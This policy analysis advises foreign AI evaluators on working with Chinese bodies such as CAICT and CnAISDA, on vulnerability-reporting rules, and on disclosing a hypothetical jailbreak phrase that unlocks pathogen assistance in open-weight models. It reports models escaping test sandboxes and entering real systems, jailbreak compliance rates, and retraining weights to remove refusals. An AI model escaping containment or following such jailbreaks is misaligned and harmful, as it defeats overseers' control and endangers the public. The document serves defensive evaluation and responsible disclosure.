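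The network's main strength is its people. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao is a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan advises the State Council. They are better placed than CAICT's engineers to explain a foreign concern to diplomats or senior officials. CnAISDA's leaders credibly claim government support, but the exact relationship is unclear, so foreigners should not treat their views as official policy. The listed address and phone number are both at Tsinghua, so in practice a letter to CnAISDA goes to the university.

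Singer and colleagues suggested the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of the network's influence at home, and asked whether concrete commitments would follow. The result was mixed, because CnAISDA's members launched the 2025 Framework there, but it has no risk thresholds or penalties.

The China Center for Information Industry Development, a CnAISDA member and another institute under MIIT, calls for some caution because it also does work for the military industry, including testing. The 2024 study treats close military links as a reason to avoid a different institution, the Peng Cheng Lab. An evaluator with sensitive results should send them to a named person at one CnAISDA member rather than to the whole network.

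#### Shanghai AI Lab, Beijing-AISI and Concordia AI

The Shanghai AI Lab runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models. As of 2024, the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, was a prominent Chinese voice on severe risks, including loss of control. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found few examples of international work by the lab at that time, though the lab intended to do more. Its researchers are the obvious people to ask about tests for chemical, biological or cyber misuse.

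Despite its short name, Beijing-AISI (the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance) is not China's national safety institute. Its dean, Zeng Yi, argued at a July 2026 seminar that the United Nations was uniquely placed to provide a central platform for AI safety, according to Global Times. The institute is a good contact for work on international principles, but a less obvious one for repeating a test at short notice.

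Concordia AI is outside the government and tracks the risks of released models on its own platform. In March 2024, it and CAICT asked for examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risks, including evaluations and red-teaming. Concordia can therefore probably introduce a foreign company or evaluator to people at CAICT as well as at developers. But it is based in Beijing and subject to Chinese law, and it can't order a company to do anything.

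### Matching the contact to the purpose

A company entering the Chinese market should start with the rule that applies to its product. It should go to the provincial office of CAC about a public chatbot and use TC260's public comment process to respond to a draft security standard. CAICT is more useful for industrial products, where MIIT's standards and the alliance's specifications matter more. A local subsidiary could join the alliance to learn about these early. None of this will help with a home regulator that rejects state-owned laboratories, as the FCC does.

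CAICT and a foreign evaluator would do best to start small when comparing test methods. They could each write 100 requests for malicious code, put all 200 to the same downloaded model, and mark the answers separately. If CAICT marked 60 answers as harmful and the evaluator marked 36, they would disagree on at least 24 and could review those together. Neither would have to reveal an unreleased model or a customer's secrets. The evaluator could run the same exercise with the Shanghai AI Lab on chemistry or biology, using questions whose answers are safe to share.

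An evaluator who wants to reach a developer's safety team should write to the developer first. Signatories of the 2024 Commitments promised to put someone in charge of AI safety and security, so an evaluator can reasonably ask a signatory for that person's name. If nobody replies, Concordia AI may know whom to try. CAICT and the alliance's safety committee could also pass on the request, and the developer might find it harder to ignore coming from them. But the developer's staff might then treat a technical question as a matter for the ministry and answer more cautiously than they would in an informal conversation at a conference.

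The best route to the government depends on which part of it the company needs:

- **MIIT:** CAICT is a sensible route, especially for technical subjects.
- **CAC:** The company should use the registration procedure or comment on a draft. CAICT might pass on a message, but nobody should count on it.
- **The foreign ministry:** CnAISDA's advisers or the company's own embassy would be better.
- **The US–China incident channel:** Only the two governments can use it, so an American company would have to ask Washington.

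### Testing Chinese models without asking anyone

Foreign governments already test Chinese open-weight models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). In the United States, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and later assessed GLM-5.2. It found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

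An evaluator does not need a Chinese partner for such a test. It can download the weights, check that the files match the developer's, and run the model on its own computers. It can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which shows what a determined criminal could get the model to do. The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot prepare for them.

But a test of downloaded weights can't show how well the developer protects its own service. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous requests when an evaluator runs the weights, and the developer's filters would have blocked 30 of those answers. People using the company's app would get 10 dangerous answers, while anyone running the weights would get all 40. A foreign evaluator with only the weights would find the 40 but not the 10. It would also need the developer's cooperation to learn how the company watches for abuse,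 whether its safety team can delay a release, and what its next model can do.

Some Chinese officials resent foreign tests. At a press conference in September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, accused "some countries" of producing misleading test reports on large AI models to discredit other countries' technology, according to Global Times. The article doesn't identify the countries or the reports. Wang made the accusation while complaining about "technological hegemony" and export controls. But Wang also treated some safety test results as evidence of danger, citing frontier models that had escaped sandboxes and entered real systems during tests.

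The accusation is not absurd, because a government that competes with China could choose tests on which Chinese models do badly. But a poor result isn't evidence of malice, and Chinese models also did poorly on CAICT's own coding test.

Evaluators can make such accusations less plausible by giving American models the same test, publishing the number of questions and the margins of error, and showing developers the results a few weeks before publication. They can also point out that Chinese standards envisage that outside evaluation bodies and security researchers will test open models, according to a Reuters report carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

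### What might CAICT or a developer have to pass on?

In July 2021, CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on security vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*). The rules took effect that September, and on September 1 MIIT opened its National Vulnerability Database (NVDB) to receive reports.

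A company that provides a network product must report a vulnerability to MIIT within two days. The report must include the product's name and version, the flaw's technical characteristics, and the harm it could do. The NVDB then sends the information to the national centre that responds to internet emergencies and to another national security centre, according to SESEC.

Sources disagree about who has to report:

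- Han Kun, the Chinese law firm, lists the two-day deadline among the duties of companies that provide network products.
- Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, applies the duty to network operators.
- The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* and Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* both describe a duty to report every vulnerability that anyone discovers.

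The wording favours Han Kun's reading, because the rules require providers to report and only encourage others to. This makes little difference to a foreign evaluator, because once it tells a Chinese developer about a software flaw, the developer has two days to tell MIIT. A foreign company that sells software in China may have the same duty for its own products.

Recorded Future says the rules also prohibit Chinese researchers from disclosing unpublished software flaws to foreign entities, but there is an exception for the company that provides the product. If CAICT found such a flaw in an American product, it could tell the American company but apparently not Britain's AI Security Institute. A foreign evaluator that hopes to exchange unpublished flaws with CAICT might therefore be able to share its own but not receive any in return.

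#### Where the reports may end up

Foreign researchers worry that Chinese hackers could use the vulnerability reports. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by a commission that advises the US Congress, asserts that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the Chinese government. Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China*, an article on research by Cary and Del Rosso, says that MIIT shares its database with the emergency response centre, which could then give access to partners, including known offensive hacking organisations.

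This research shows how a report could reach hackers, but its evidence that any particular report did is weaker. The first step is not in doubt, because MIIT openly says it shares reports with the centre. A cautious evaluator should assume that the later steps are possible.

It is less clear how far the rules apply to AI. Officials wrote them more than a year before ChatGPT's release. A bug that lets an attacker take over the server running a model is an ordinary software vulnerability, but a jailbreak may not be.

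On 12 December 2025 CAICT launched a vulnerability database specifically for AI products, under the guidance of MIIT's cybersecurity bureau, according to Zhitong Finance (2025). CAICT is to collect and verify reports and urge companies to fix their products promptly. The database is a sensible place for a foreign evaluator to report an ordinary bug. But because CAICT helps to run MIIT's own reporting system, it would be unwise to expect it to keep a flaw from the ministry. Chinese law also obliges organisations to support state security, according to Recorded Future, so any promise of secrecy from CAICT would be hard to rely on.

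### The warning about Claude Code

MIIT issued its warning about a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through the NVDB on 8 July 2026. According to Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*, MIIT said a built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information, including a user's region and identity identifiers, to remote servers without consent. The warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196.

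Anthropic acknowledged that the code existed but gave a different account of its purpose. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the product, described it as an experiment that began in March, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. It was meant to stop unauthorised resellers and "distillation", which means training a competing model on another model's answers. Anthropic later said the code checked a device's time zone and whether requests came through a domain linked to an unsupported region or a known problematic entity (AFP's *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026)).

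*Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said people in China were never authorised to use Claude Code. That is relevant to why Anthropic wanted to identify them, but it doesn't answer the complaint about consent, since the code was hidden from every user who had those versions. However, "backdoor" usually means a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system, and by Anthropic's account the code was closer to covert tracking.

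The NVDB's advice was milder than its language. It told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code, but did not tell them to stop using Claude Code. Alibaba had already told its staff that it would ban the tool from 10 July.

These accounts of the warning do not mention CAICT, and there is so far no evidence that it was involved. Its involvement is plausible because its database for AI products seems to be one of the specialised parts of MIIT's vulnerability system, and checking a report about an AI coding tool is the sort of work CAICT took on in December 2025. But specialist media had published the allegations a week before the warning, and the ministry has other technical bodies it could have asked.

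The timing also helps show what a private contact could achieve. The tracking code was already public knowledge when the NVDB issued its warning, and Anthropic had released versions without it. Talking to CAICT that week might have softened the wording, but to prevent the dispute, Anthropic would have had to explain or remove the code before anyone else found it.

### A hypothetical case: a dangerous flaw in an open model

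In a hypothetical case, a non-profit evaluator in London downloads an open-weight model from a Chinese company that signed the 2024 Commitments. It finds that adding one odd phrase to a request makes the model give useful help with a dangerous pathogen in 46 of 50 attempts, compared with 1 of 50 without the phrase.

The evaluator should first make sure the problem is real. It downloads the model again, repeats the test on another computer, and has a biologist judge whether the answers would help anyone. It also tries the phrase on other models and finds that it works on two more from different Chinese companies.

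#### Whom to tell, and what to withhold

| Recipient | When | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Day 1 | The full results, over a secure connection |
| The developer | Day 2, after legal advice | A summary and a harmless demonstration, then the phrase |
| The other two developers | Day 2 | The same, for their own models |
| Concordia AI | Day 4, if a developer hasn't replied | The developer's name and a request for an introduction |
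| CAICT | Day 7, if there is still no reply | A summary without the phrase |
| The public | After a fix, or after about 90 days | The type of risk and the success rate |

The evaluator would go to the British institute first because it can check the biology and knows which information British law might stop the evaluator from sending abroad. If criminals were already using the phrase, the evaluator would also need the government's help to warn other countries and would shorten the whole timetable.

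The developer has to reproduce the flaw, but it can do so without a recipe for a pathogen. The evaluator can show that the phrase also makes the model write an insult it would normally refuse to write. Once a named member of the safety team has confirmed that demonstration, the evaluator sends the phrase. It never sends the dangerous answers, its full list of biology questions or the names of its experts. It also assumes that MIIT may learn the phrase within two days, whether or not the flaw legally counts as a vulnerability.

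A foreign company or evaluator should contact CAICT after the developers, because CAICT can't repair the model and each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. If all the developers have replied, there may be no need to tell CAICT before a fix. If one hasn't replied, CAICT can find the right person at that company and make the request harder to ignore. The message should go to someone on the alliance's safety committee, such as Hu Naying. It should state the model's version, the type of risk and the success rate, and ask for a contact at the company and a list of anyone else CAICT tells.

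The evaluator may also need to contact the websites and cloud companies that distribute the model, because the developer can release a corrected version but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. For the same reason, the evaluator should not publish the phrase even after 90 days.

#### Which promise to cite

The second of the 2024 Commitments is the most useful to cite, because the company promised to red-team each model before every release or update. The evaluator could offer to help test the next update, which would sound less accusatory than complaining about the last one. The evaluator can cite the first commitment when asking for a responsible person. It also mentions "appropriate" precautions for open releases. If the company fixes the model quietly, the evaluator can cite the fifth, in which companies promise to tell the public about their models' risks. The cooperation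 clause of the 2025 Framework is a weaker basis, since this company may never have accepted it.

#### How to tell whether the channel works

A polite acknowledgement would not be worth much. The evaluator should look for these signs:

- A technical employee of the developer replies within a week and gets a similar success rate.
- The developer releases a corrected model or warns its users.
- CAICT, if the evaluator has contacted it, says whom it told, and a developer that had ignored the evaluator gets in touch.
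- No confidential detail turns up anywhere else. The evaluator can give each recipient a slightly different description of the flaw, so that it can trace a leak.

It should then test the corrected model with the original phrase and many variations, because the developer may have blocked only the exact words. If none of 50 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent (a rough upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts). With 300 failed attempts, the limit falls to 1 percent. The extra 250 attempts are worthwhile when the model might give help with a pathogen.

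An evaluator that expects to need CAICT one day should test the channel before an emergency. To avoid revealing anything secret, it could send CAICT a jailbreak that is already public, along with its success rate on a downloaded Chinese model, and ask CAICT to repeat the test. If CAICT's engineers reply with their own result and a question about the method, the evaluator has found people worth contacting about a serious problem. If a month passes without a reply, it should focus on the developers' own safety teams instead.
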